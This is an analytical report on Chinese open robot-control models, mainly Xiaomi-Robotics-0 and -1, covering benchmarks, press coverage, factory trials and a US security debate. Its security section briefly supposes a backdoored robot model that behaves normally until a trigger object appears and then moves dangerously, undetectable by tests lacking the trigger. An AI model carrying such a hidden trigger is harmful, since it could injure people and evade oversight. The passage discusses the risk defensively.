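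No published test seems to compare LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on the same robot under the same conditions. On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VLA scored 88.6% in tidy scenes, and Xiaomi's model scored 40.5%. Robbyant trained its model on 25,000 demonstrations from randomized scenes in addition to 2,500 from tidy ones, and adding similar data made a large difference for AHA-WAM. The gap may therefore come mostly from the training data used for the benchmark.

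LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi's model can be compared indirectly because both were tested against π0.5. With 130 demonstrations per task, LingBot-VLA did somewhat better than π0.5 on GM-100. With a similar number, Xiaomi's model did much worse than π0.5 on RoboDojo's real robots. The two tests used different robots and tasks, and Robbyant tested its own model, while RoboDojo's test was independent. Still, LingBot-VLA is probably the better starting point for a laboratory with an unusual robot and only a few hours of recordings. Xiaomi's model makes more sense for someone who has plenty of recordings of one repetitive job and needs it done quickly.

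It is less certain that the variety of robots made the difference. AgiBot's partners trained GO-1 on a single type, the AgiBot G1, and then moved it to others. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) reports that the model learned to fold cloth on new robots from fewer than 200 demonstrations, and that it improved faster with additional data than models pre-trained on many robots. Its explanation is that arms built differently can still move their grippers along the same path.

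Wu, Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Nvidia's GR00T was well behind π0.5 on three of their robots but level with it on the fourth, the Galaxea R1 Pro. They attribute this to the large amount of R1 Pro data in GR00T's pre-training. If they are right, pre-training on many kinds of robots helps partly because the user's own robot is more likely to be among them. The amount and variety of training data also changed together in these models, so neither result shows which matters more.

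### How the field has changed since February

Robbyant published a second version, LingBot-VLA 2.0, in July 2026. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 60,000 hours of training data. Of these, 50,000 hours come from 20 types of robot, and the other 10,000 are first-person videos of people using their hands. Software estimates the positions of the camera and hands in each video, and the path of the hands takes the place of a robot's recorded movement.

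The new model can also control heads, waists, wheeled bases and hands with fingers. It describes every robot with the same list of 55 numbers, in which each place has a fixed meaning. For example, 14 places are for arm joints, so a robot with two six-jointed arms fills 12 of them and leaves the other two empty, along with the places for any body parts it lacks. This lets one network learn from all 20 types of robot.

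The action network is now a mixture of experts. In *RoboSeed*, each movement token uses four of 32 experts, plus one that always runs. The aim is to let different parts specialize without making each prediction much slower. During training, the model also predicts features of the scene at the end of the action chunk, which should make it account for the results of its movements.

LingBot-VLA 2.0 used three times as much data as the first version but performed only slightly better. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested only nine of the 100 tasks, apparently with ten attempts at each. On the AgileX robot, version 2.0 succeeded 31 times in 90, the first version 27 times and π0.5 29 times. On the Galaxea R1 Pro, both versions of LingBot-VLA succeeded 14 times and π0.5 eight times. Across the two robots, version 2.0 had four more successes than the first version in 180 attempts, which could easily be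 chance. OpenDriveLab warns that the change in lighting between morning and afternoon can be enough to alter a model's success rate.

The new model did complete more of the individual steps, and it handled jobs that Xiaomi's February model, which controlled only a pair of arms, wasn't built for. One job was to drive to a kitchen island, collect a drink and two pieces of fruit, and put them in a refrigerator. The new model succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts and π0.5 in 7. When the robot started up to 10 centimeters from its usual position and the objects were new, the new model succeeded twice and π0.5 once.

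X Square Robot also released an open model, Wall-OSS-0.5, on 28 May (X Square Robot, 2026). It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on data from more than 20 types of robot, and its model card, *Wall-OSS-0.5*, says the company designed it to work on real robots without further training. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a July update, describes a version that outputs movements for a Unitree humanoid, a two-armed robot and a hand with fingers. Xiaomi trained its own successor model on over 100,000 hours of recordings, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

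Alibaba's Qwen team presented its own robot model in May. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) combines the Qwen vision-language model with a diffusion transformer that uses flow matching, the same general design as Xiaomi's. It covers navigation as well as handling objects, and a text prompt specifies which robot it is controlling. Alibaba now competes with the companies that build on its models, and the basic combination of Qwen and an action network no longer distinguishes any of them.

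A more serious challenge comes from outside this group. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a November 2026 paper from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues let a general AI model command robot arms directly and adjust its actions during the task. Without any training on demonstrations of the tasks, it succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts on real robots. Its failure rate was a twentieth that of a strong VLA model, which implies that the VLA model failed about three times in four.

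If this result holds for more tasks, companies may have less reason to collect tens of thousands of hours of robot recordings. But a success rate doesn't measure how fast the robot worked, and for repetitive jobs such as folding towels, a small model that produces a second of movement in 80 milliseconds could still be the better choice.

### Why so many Chinese companies publish their models

Government support is one reason there are so many of these companies. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), traces how the technology became a national priority. The government named embodied AI an industry of the future in its annual work report in March 2025, and the Communist Party's Central Committee later recommended it as a source of growth for the next five-year plan. Officials hope robots will raise productivity and help care for an aging population.

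Much of the money comes from cities and provinces. Beijing set up a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for AI and robotics, and Shanghai started an embodied AI fund with 560 million yuan. Each region tries to build on what it already has, such as chips in Beijing and complete robots in Guangdong and Zhejiang. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that local governments could pay for the same work several times, as they did with electric cars, but add that the wasteful competition among carmakers also produced real advances. Some of this duplication seems to have begun already, since seven models came out in six months and six of them are based on Qwen.

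Public money helps explain why companies build robot models, but it explains less well why they give them away, since a subsidized company could keep its model secret. Publishing models probably helps AgiBot and Unitree sell robots. A laboratory is more likely to buy a Unitree G1 if a free model already controls it. The two companies' non-commercial licenses fit this explanation, because they let researchers use the models but stop other robot makers from building them into products. AgiBot (2025) gives the broader aim of lowering technical barriers and speeding up the industry's development.

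Alibaba has a cloud business, and developers often rent servers to train robot models. Alibaba probably benefits more from training than from daily use, since models of this size can run on a graphics card next to the robot. Ant Group is mainly a payments company, so I don't see why it would publish for either reason. Wu, Lu and colleagues say they want to encourage harder tasks and better testing standards. It also helps Robbyant if other researchers adopt a test on which its model does well.

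Spirit AI published its weights so that others could check its place in the RoboChallenge ranking. A first place that nobody can verify is worth little to a startup's investors or customers. The company also wanted to attract recruits, as Xiaomi did.

These companies also give up less by publishing their models than it seems, because the base models and general design are public and a rival could build something similar anyway. Recordings are much harder to copy, and most of the companies keep theirs private, with AgiBot the main exception. Robbyant released the data for its GM-100 tests, but its list of public material does not include the 20,000 hours of recordings used to train its model.

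The terms may become stricter as the models become more valuable. Galaxea, a Chinese robot maker, requires contact details to download its newer model, G0.5. The license depends on the date of the files, and the company now labels the permissive Apache 2.0 license "Legacy".

### Open models from the United States

American companies publish robot models too. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia made the weights of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 public, which allowed Robbyant to compare LingBot-VLA with them. MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, is more open than Xiaomi's release because its training data is also public.

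Chinese and American models also depend on each other. Xiaomi trained on MolmoAct's data and on DROID, a dataset project led by American universities, while MolmoAct uses a Qwen language model from Alibaba. China stands out for how many of its companies published at almost the same time.

### The security objection

Some American politicians see the spread of Chinese open models as a danger. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report about it. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report warns that American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customize, and that removing them later would take years. It recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

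The Record's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, none of which is a robot company, but the concern about dependence applies to robots as well. If a factory had trained a Chinese model on hundreds of hours of its own recordings and then switched to another model, it could keep the recordings but would have to repeat the training and testing. A faulty or manipulated model can also cause a robot to injure someone, which isn't a concern with a chatbot. On the military side, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer cite a prediction in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, that embodied AI will lead to weapons that can make more decisions by themselves.

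The usual reply is that users control an open model once they have downloaded it. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 can run on a computer with no internet connection, where it can't send camera images to anyone, and Xiaomi can't change or switch off that copy. An online service from any country offers less protection on both points.

This addresses worries about spying better than worries about sabotage. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular object and then make a dangerous movement. Nobody can find such behavior by reading Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 4.7 billion parameters, and tests will miss it unless they include the trigger. There is no evidence that Xiaomi or any of the other companies has done this. Whatever a model's origin, it is sensible to have separate software limit the arm's speed, force and reach.

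The code that comes with the weights needs checking too. Hugging Face tags GO-1 as "custom_code", which means that loading the model runs code its developers wrote. Unlike the weights, this code is readable, so a programmer can check it before running it.

The House report's proposal could be hard to apply to robots. A rule against Chinese models might also cover American ones built on them, such as MolmoAct, unless it defined how much Chinese work a model may contain. So far, no US measure seems to specifically target open robot models. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Any resulting tariffs could raise the US price of a Unitree robot, but they would not apply to a free download of Xiaomi's weights.

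## How did the press read the release?

Most early articles presented Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as a phone maker's move into robotics. They were short and relied heavily on Xiaomi's own announcement. Commentators also made larger claims about home robots, robots for Xiaomi's factories and an "Android" for the whole industry. The February release only partly supported these claims.

### A phone maker enters robotics

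Gizmochina introduced Xiaomi as a company that is known for phones and smart-home gear and now "wants a place in robotics research too". Root-Nation and GizChina expressed the same idea in their titles, *Xiaomi is entering the robotics industry* and *From smartphones to robots*.

Xiaomi had been showing robots since 2021, so the release did not mark its entry into robotics. According to GMT8 Press, Lei Jun's post announcing the model described Xiaomi as an early entrant to the field. Stuff opened its article of 13 February by teasing readers who hadn't noticed the company's robots. The label "phone maker" was also out of date, since Xiaomi had been selling cars for almost two years. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was, however, the first large model for controlling robots that the company had released.

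GizChina also presented the release as the next step after MiMo, which it called a ChatGPT rival. The robot model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, but a reader could easily conclude from this account that it was developed from MiMo. Of the coverage discussed here, only Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi announces its first open source robot model* mentioned Qwen, and it didn't say that Qwen belongs to another company.

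Notebookcheck's 12 February article was mainly about openness and contrasted Xiaomi with the "many other companies" that keep their robot software secret. Xiaomi's closest rivals were not among those companies. Physical Intelligence had published the weights of π0.5, and at least four Chinese companies had released open robot models in the previous month. Xiaomi also withheld some material, including its Lego and towel recordings and, until April, the post-training code.

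The Chinese business press gave readers more of this context. National Business Daily's July report on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* links to its earlier headlines, which announced Alibaba's RynnBrain on 10 February and Xiaomi's model two days later. On 25 February, the newspaper reported in one headline that Honor, another phone maker, was about to present its first humanoid robot and that a robotics investment fund had taken in more than 1.8 billion yuan in about six days, so investors were already enthusiastic about robots.

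### What reporters checked and what they repeated

None of the February articles quotes an outside researcher or names a rival model, and none of the reporters seems to have run the software. That is normal for short technology news, but it means six articles repeating a claim are no better evidence than Xiaomi's announcement alone.

The claim about beating 30 other models came from Lei's post on Weibo, and it changed a little as it spread:

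| Outlet | How it compared the model with rivals |
|---|---|
| GMT8 Press | Best results so far, in comparisons with 30 other models |
| Gasgoo | Outperformed 30 competing models |
| Gizmochina | "Reportedly" outperformed around 30 |
| GizChina | Outperformed dozens of competing systems |
| Notebookcheck | A LIBERO score "much higher than many competing models" |
| Root-Nation | State-of-the-art results, with no number of rivals |
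| Stuff | No comparison |

None of the outlets mentioned that each rival was missing from at least one of the three benchmarks. Notebookcheck's account is true of the older models in Xiaomi's tables, but the best rival on LIBERO was only half a percentage point behind Xiaomi's model.

Gizmochina and Root-Nation also repeated a claim that the model had set records in real-world tests. Xiaomi designed the Lego and towel tests itself and compared its model with only one outside model, π0.5, so there was no earlier record to break.

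Root-Nation's article adds little as a second source because it follows Gizmochina's almost paragraph by paragraph. Both use the same towel example, and both hedge the claim that the model keeps its reasoning ability, Gizmochina with "at least in theory" and Root-Nation with "at least according to the company". One probably paraphrased the other, or both paraphrased a third article.

The hedge was justified, because the model had lost some of its vision-language skills, especially with charts. Gasgoo reported without qualification that the model had retained its ability to answer questions about images. Reporters could have checked this in the technical report, although it reached arXiv only on 13 February, a day after some of the articles came out.

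#### Mistakes about how it works

Several outlets misunderstood why the robot can move without pausing. The asynchronous version avoids pauses by computing the next chunk of movements before the current one ends. Notebookcheck instead credited the separation of "thinking" from movement control, and Stuff gave a similar explanation, but the synchronous version has the same two parts and still pauses.

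GizChina added that the robot keeps moving even when a complex command takes longer to process. But a complex command needs about the same computing time as a simple one like "fold the towel", because the model doesn't write out any reasoning before it moves. GizChina also wrote that the robot reacts "instantly" to changes, which is too strong, because about 100 milliseconds pass between new camera images and the first movement based on them.

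Another mistake makes the training data sound more varied than it was. Notebookcheck described it as 200 million "distinct robot movements", but the figure counts timesteps. At 30 timesteps a second, a robot that takes 50 seconds to fold one towel adds 1,500 to the total.

Of the February articles, Stuff's gives the best idea of what the model could do. It told readers that the tests used only a pair of arms, whereas Notebookcheck illustrated its article with a picture of the humanoid CyberOne. Stuff had also looked at the training data, which prompted its jokes about Lego and towels. It still found the Lego demonstration fairly impressive and suggested that anyone who doubted the claims could download the model and try it.

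### Where "physical intelligence" came from

According to Gizmochina, Xiaomi regards visual understanding, language comprehension and real-time action as the core of what the company calls "physical intelligence". Root-Nation called this combination the basis of the "concept" of physical intelligence. Notebookcheck went further and described the model as "designed to standardize physical intelligence", without attributing the claim to anyone or explaining what the standard would be.

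The phrase does not appear in GMT8 Press's summary of Lei's Weibo post or in Gasgoo's report. Both used "embodied", the more common term in China. The phrase most likely came from a longer announcement that Xiaomi published in Chinese, probably as 物理智能, the literal equivalent. Xiaomi's English material was more technical. The abstract of *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes the model as "optimized for high performance and fast and smooth real-time execution", and the release page uses almost the same words.

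Xiaomi did not coin the term "physical intelligence". A US company of that name had been publishing robot models since 2024. The definition fits every VLA model since RT-2, so readers of the coverage could easily have mistaken an ordinary description of the field for something special about Xiaomi.

By the middle of 2026, Xiaomi was using another term, "Physical AI", on its robotics website. It wrote there that true intelligence must go beyond "digital screens" to understand and change the real world, much as Luo Fuli had argued in December. The term was already popular. In July, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi recalled that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had predicted at the start of the year that physical AI would soon have its "ChatGPT moment".

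Chinese commentators later applied the term "physical AI" to everything Xiaomi makes. On 4 September, the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published *全生态物理 AI 落地，小米的主场攻防战* (roughly, "Physical AI arrives across the whole ecosystem: Xiaomi's battle on home ground"). The article argued that AI advanced first in the digital world, where text, pictures and code are easy to turn into training data, and must now deal with physical surroundings to be more useful to industry. In this view, robots are one part of a larger plan, whereas the February coverage presented Xiaomi as a phone maker trying something new.

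### The next device for the home

Xiaomi calls its product range "Human x Car x Home". Its phones, cars and household appliances are meant to work together, and a robot could be the next device in the range.

*Changing Lanes to Overtake*, an unsigned essay on the investment platform Longport, makes this argument at length. Longport states that the views are the author's alone, and the tone is enthusiastic, so the essay is useful as an example of the optimistic view, not as evidence for it. It argues that Tesla has driving data but knows little about life indoors, while Apple has no car. Xiaomi's robot, by contrast, would arrive in a home full of Xiaomi devices. It could adjust the air conditioner, borrow computing power from the television and use the floor map that a robot vacuum has already made.

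Some of this is plausible. A floor map would help a mobile robot find the kitchen, and Xiaomi already had shops and customers for household devices. But a floor map would not help the robot pick up a towel. A model like Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needs recordings that pair camera images with movements to learn that, and phones and air conditioners don't produce them in normal use. Nothing in Xiaomi's description of its training data suggests that any of the data came from its cars or appliances.

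The connected home also makes a robot a little less necessary. If a phone can already switch on the air conditioner, a robot doesn't need to press the button. A household robot would be most useful for jobs that involve ordinary objects, such as laundry and dishes, which are the jobs Xiaomi's other devices help with least.

The essay also overstates what the model could do. It says the model used "force feedback" and describes robots handling tools with their fingers, but the February model received no force readings and controlled simple grippers. The model also could not exchange information with a television or a vacuum cleaner.

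The release was weak evidence for a home robot. Xiaomi had not announced a household robot, a price or a sales target, and it had not tested the model in an unfamiliar home. The towel result did show that the model could handle soft objects, which any robot that does housework will have to do.

### Workers for Xiaomi's factories

On 2 March, about three weeks after the release, Lei published an article on his WeChat account saying that humanoid robots using Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as their base had begun "internships" at the company's car plant, according to Zhang and Xing's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reports that he expected large numbers of humanoid robots to work in Xiaomi's factories within five years.

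This argument fits the February model better than the argument about homes does. Xiaomi owns the factory, so it can choose the task, keep the cameras and lighting the same, and record as many demonstrations as it needs. The model did well under such conditions in the towel and Lego tests, with hundreds of hours of practice on a single job. Xiaomi would also be its own first customer, so it would not have to persuade anyone else to buy an unproven robot.

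There were still large gaps between what Xiaomi had shown and what a car plant needs. A car plant already has conventional robots, so a model that interprets camera images is worth its extra cost and risk only for jobs that vary too much for a fixed script. Xiaomi had also tested its model on taking things apart, but most work in a car plant is putting things together. In the Lego test, the faster, asynchronous robots lost slightly more bricks.

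The most skeptical article about Xiaomi's plans seems to be eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* (3 March 2026). Lei had written that the average time between failures and the success rate on single tasks were improving, but eWeek pointed out that he gave no detailed figures, no breakdown of failures and no independent confirmation. It asked how many hours the robots worked per shift, how often people had to step in, and what a robot did when a part was misaligned.

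These details matter because readers can't tell from the word "improving" how often a robot fails, and even a success rate that sounds high can mean frequent interruptions. Suppose a robot handles one part a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and succeeds 99% of the time. It will fail about five times per shift, so somebody will have to help it roughly every 100 minutes. At 99.9%, it would need help only about once every two shifts.

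eWeek did see the open release as a good sign. It argued that Xiaomi was publishing code that outsiders could inspect instead of asking the public to trust an edited video. This is true of the base model, but the factory robots also used further sensing and reinforcement learning, which were not part of the February release. Outsiders could inspect the starting point without being able to tell how well the robots loaded nuts.

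Few outlets other than eWeek criticized the release. No major newspaper or financial analyst seems to have published a skeptical assessment of the model in the weeks that followed. Perhaps few were interested, since a free research model with no product attached would have had little effect on Xiaomi's sales in 2026.

### An Android for robots

The Longport essay calls the release an "Android moment". It argues that Xiaomi is defining the basic protocol for robots everywhere by giving its model away, and will become the foundation of the industry as other developers build on its work.

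Google's Android did spread partly because phone makers could use it for free. It became hard to replace because the same apps ran on phones from many manufacturers. Each new app made all of those phones more useful, and a manufacturer that left Android would lose the apps. Google could afford to give the system away because it earned money from search, advertising and its app store.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 doesn't lock in its users to a comparable degree. One laboratory training it to fold towels doesn't help another whose robot has different arms and has to pack boxes. Users can also switch quite easily, because their recordings work with other models, as Xiaomi showed when it trained π0.5 on its own recordings. They have to repeat the training but don't lose a library of apps.

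The timing was also poor for setting a standard. Several similar open models were already available, and Xiaomi had not released its post-training code. Xiaomi also didn't announce a common format for robot recordings or a common set of commands for robot arms, either of which would be closer to the kind of protocol the essay describes.

Alibaba's position in February was the most like Google's, because its Qwen models were the base for Xiaomi's model and most of that model's Chinese rivals.

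The essay's argument about hardware is better. It reports that Xiaomi has invested in makers of chips, sensors and reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints). A free model that makes robots more useful could increase demand for those parts, even if the model never becomes a standard. But the essay gives no figures for Xiaomi's investments, and as of February Xiaomi had not announced a robot for sale that ran the new model.

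## Did Xiaomi follow the release with better models and working robots?

Xiaomi's next robot model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, was clearly better than the first, and by November 2026 two of the company's humanoids had worked an eight-hour shift in its car factory. Xiaomi has published far more evidence about the model than about the factory robots.

### A hundred thousand hours without a robot

Xiaomi presented Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 16 July and open-sourced it on 5 August. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release covers everything from post-training on a real robot to running the finished model, and includes benchmark code. After the February release, users waited ten weeks for the post-training code.

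The biggest change was in the training data. Xiaomi recorded its own data for the February model by teleoperation, which occupies a robot and an operator for every hour recorded. For the new model, Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of data from the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a hand-held gripper with a camera. A person uses the gripper to do ordinary jobs in places such as kitchens and offices, and the gripper's path takes the place of a robot's recorded movement.

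The recordings total more than 50 times the February model's estimated 1,850 hours. They cover more than 1,700 settings, including homes, businesses, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

Labelling this much data by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of equal length and used a Qwen model to describe what changed in each one. For example, the right gripper might close on a cup and the cup might end up in the sink. The robot model then learns to produce the movement that leads from the current image to the described result.

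People don't normally give instructions in this form, and a hand-held gripper differs from a robot. Xiaomi therefore continued training on about 10,000 hours of recordings with ordinary commands. Its own robots supplied more than 7,200 of these hours, many in real homes, where they tidied sofas, sorted shoe cabinets and put away kitchenware. The rest came from open robot datasets and over 1,000 hours of UMI recordings that people had labelled.

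To learn from both people and robots, the model needs a way to describe movement that suits both. Xiaomi describes each target relative to the gripper's current position and direction:

aₜ₊ᵢ = Tₜ⁻¹ T̂ₜ₊ᵢ

Tₜ is the gripper's position and orientation now, and T̂ₜ₊ᵢ is the target i steps later. If both are measured from a different starting point, each is multiplied by the same change of coordinates G, which then cancels out:

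(GTₜ)⁻¹(GT̂ₜ₊ᵢ) = Tₜ⁻¹ T̂ₜ₊ᵢ

"Five centimeters forward" is therefore the same action whether a person holds the gripper in a shop or a robot arm holds it in a laboratory. But the robot may not be able to make the movement, since a human arm can reach into places where a robot's elbow would hit a cabinet.

### What Xiaomi kept and what it changed

The new model still combines Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (VLM), with a diffusion transformer (DiT) that turns noise into movement in five steps. The VLM still learns about movement by predicting several candidate movements, and Xiaomi also continues to mix image-and-text data into the training to preserve the VLM's other skills.

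The order of training is different. In February, Xiaomi trained the VLM first and then froze it while the DiT learned. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes training both at once, with a combined loss:

L = L_flow + L_candidates + 0.1 × L_text

The three parts measure errors in the DiT's movements, the VLM's candidate movements, and the VLM's answers to image-and-text examples. For each robot example, the VLM runs once and the DiT trains on four different amounts of noise. This gives the smaller DiT more training without running the larger VLM again.

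The DiT is also larger. In the 5-billion-parameter version, it has 36 layers, one for each layer of the VLM, compared with 16 in the February model. The new model can control a robot's waist and wheeled base as well as its arms, so the robot can work in more than one place.

### Does more data make a better robot?

Xiaomi tested this by training versions of the 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of UMI data. With the two smaller amounts, the error on recordings kept out of training first fell and then rose, which suggests that the model had started to memorize its training data. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling. Larger models also made smaller errors, but the amount of data mattered more than model size.

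Xiaomi also trained the models further on robot recordings and tested them on real robots, because a lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean a robot does its job better. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organize a table and tidy a sofa. The training had covered these tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

| Model size | UMI pre-training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | None | 26% |
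| 5 billion | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5 billion | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5 billion | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2 billion | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10 billion | 20,000 hours | 79% |

This is the best evidence in Xiaomi's 2026 work that its robots can cope with unfamiliar places. The first row also shows how the model does without the pre-training, a comparison that was missing in February. The robot never succeeded with the shoes without pre-training, but it succeeded 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of it.

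However, the experiment stops at 20,000 hours, so it doesn't show what the other 80,000 added. If each further doubling added six points, as the last one did, 100,000 hours would raise the success rate to about 89%. The true figure could well be lower, since the gain had already shrunk from about eight points in each of the two previous doublings.

### Learning a new job in under ten hours

Xiaomi also tested how quickly the model could learn four jobs that were not in its robot training data. It used 36 hours of recordings in total, or nine per job on average, and then repeated the test with four times as many. Each model had ten attempts per job:

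| Job | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

With the smaller dataset, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. The results for single jobs are less reliable. For instance, the apparent drop in printer refilling after more training is only one fewer success in ten attempts.

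π0.5 probably started at a disadvantage, because Xiaomi's model had already trained on thousands of hours from the company's own robots. A laboratory with different arms might see a smaller gap. But the improvement on Xiaomi's own earlier model is plain, since the February model never managed to load the laundry with the smaller dataset.

### Higher scores on hard benchmarks

On RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 57.4% of the tasks, compared with 46.6% for the previous leader, ABot-M0.6. Most of that lead came from one group of tasks:

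| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 18 | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Several skills, combination seen in training | 16 | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Several skills, new combination | 16 | 32.1% | 7.9% |

Tasks that require a robot to combine skills in new ways account for about 70% of the lead. This is a better sign than a small gain on every task, because memorized movements are of little help in such tasks. Even so, the model failed at about two-thirds of them.

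Xiaomi led 74.5% to 72.6% on the older RoboCasa benchmark, but that could be chance because the benchmark has only 24 tasks. It led by more, 59.1% to 53.2%, on VLABench, which tests whether a robot understands less direct instructions.

RoboDojo gives the best comparison with the February model. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 13.93% of tasks, more than three times the February model's 4.18% but far below the 76% that human operators complete. With credit for partly finished tasks, it scored 20.07, compared with 6.93 for the February model and a previous best of 13.07.

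The new model did worst on open tasks, completing 3.58% of them. It completed 6.56% of the memory tasks, about half as many as the best model on those tasks, because it used only the current images in this test.

Xiaomi's robotics team also won two competitions in June, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* (2026). At a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, its anonymous entry came first with a success rate of 40.89%, the only one above 40%. At the robotics conference ICRA, the team won with a success rate of 94%. Gasgoo doesn't name the models behind these entries, so the wins are stronger evidence of the team's ability than of either model's quality.

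### Making training scenes with U0 and U1

Even 7,200 hours in real homes can include only some of the tables, lamps and wallpaper that a robot might encounter. Xiaomi has released two models that change the pictures in existing recordings so that one demonstration can replace many, though neither model controls a robot.

The first, Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, came out on 15 July and has 38 billion parameters. It can move a demonstration to a different setting, using a written description of the new scene and depth maps, which record how far away each part of the scene is. It then creates matching pictures for all the robot's cameras. Users can describe the work surface, background, lighting, target objects and other objects separately.

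Because the robot and the target stay in the same place, the recorded movements still fit the new pictures. A recording of a towel on a white table in daylight can become one of a towel on a wooden table at night. The pictures from different cameras also have to agree. If the towel's corner moved in the wrist camera's picture but not in the overhead one, the robot would learn from a scene that could not exist.

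U0 can also create the first images of a new scene and generate a video of what might happen next. At launch, Xiaomi said faster software had cut the time to generate an image from seven and a half minutes to 5.44 seconds. The speed matters because a single recording contains thousands of images.

Xiaomi reports in its paper's abstract that π0.5's success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from 36.9% to 63.2% with data from U0. In its launch material, the company instead calls the 26.3-point gain an increase in task progress, a measure that gives credit for unfinished tasks. The results for U1 show that the choice of measure makes a large difference.

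#### U1 and the one-hour demonstration

Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, released on 2 December, has 34 billion parameters. It edits pictures from a robot's head camera and both wrist cameras following one written instruction, such as to remove a cup or change the background. TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026) reports that Xiaomi released the weights and training code under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

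As a picture editor, U1 is barely ahead of general models. In Xiaomi's own test of 336 scenes, it scored 6.56 overall and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 scored 6.52, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米发布Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026). The effect on robots is much more impressive. Xiaomi recorded between one and eight hours of demonstrations for each of five tasks, including shelving books and putting earbuds in their case, and tested the robot in places it had not seen:

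| Measure | Original recordings only | With edited recordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 11.1% | 82.2% |
| Average progress through a task | 48.3% | 93.6% |
| Completed: storing seasoning bottles, one hour of data | 0% | 88.9% |
| Completed: bagging fruit, one hour of data | 0% | 88.9% |

*小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (杨, 2026) reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned from these recordings. Without the edited data, the robot got almost halfway through the average task but finished only one in nine, so a gain in progress doesn't necessarily mean a gain in success.

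The percentages fit nine attempts per task, or 45 in total. If so, the robot succeeded five times before and 37 times after. The test is small, but the difference is too large to be luck.

Editing has limits, though. If U1 moves the object that the robot is supposed to grasp, the recorded movement leads to the wrong place, so the edited picture needs a new movement. Adding clutter or changing the lighting avoids this problem but doesn't teach the robot a new way to grasp. These edits also do little to prepare the robot for a moved camera, the change that hurt the February model most on LIBERO-Plus, because U0 keeps the original camera position.

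### From loading nuts to an eight-hour shift

Lei Jun announced the factory trials in March without giving success rates, along with his goal of having large numbers of humanoids in Xiaomi's factories within five years. The company published its first detailed figures in July:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Loading self-tapping nuts | 90.2% success |
| July | Loading self-tapping nuts | 98% success |
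| July | Sorting side panels for the center console | 90% success |
| July | Folding empty parts bins | 90% success |
| November | Sorting side panels | Eight-hour shift, no success rate given |

The July figures come from TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), which puts the human success rate for the nuts one percentage point above the robot's. Even that small gap would mean the robot fails about twice as often as humans if they succeed 99% of the time.

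Parolari (2026) reports in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the robots work to a 76-second cycle. An eight-hour shift allows about 379 cycles. At a 90.2% success rate, the robot would fail 37 times per shift, and at 98% it would fail about eight times, or roughly once an hour. A person would fail about four times. Parolari adds that the robots still needed human help.

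Sorting the side panels is probably the most demanding of the factory tasks. The robot has to find the right panel in a bin and slide it into a slot in a rack. The panels are large, irregular and slightly flexible, so a small change in grip can move the far edge a long way. 辛 (2026) writes in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* that when a panel doesn't go in, the robot senses the resistance, adjusts the angle and tries again. It also holds on to the edge of the bin when it leans forward. In the bin-folding task, one robot puts the bin in front of another, which folds it.

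辛's article is promotional and ranks Xiaomi's robots alongside those that the US company Figure has tested at a BMW plant. Its main evidence is an uncut 15-minute video of the panel task. If that task also runs on a 76-second cycle, the video shows about 12 panels. A robot with a 90% success rate would complete 12 in a row more than a quarter of the time, so one good video adds little evidence beyond the published success rate.

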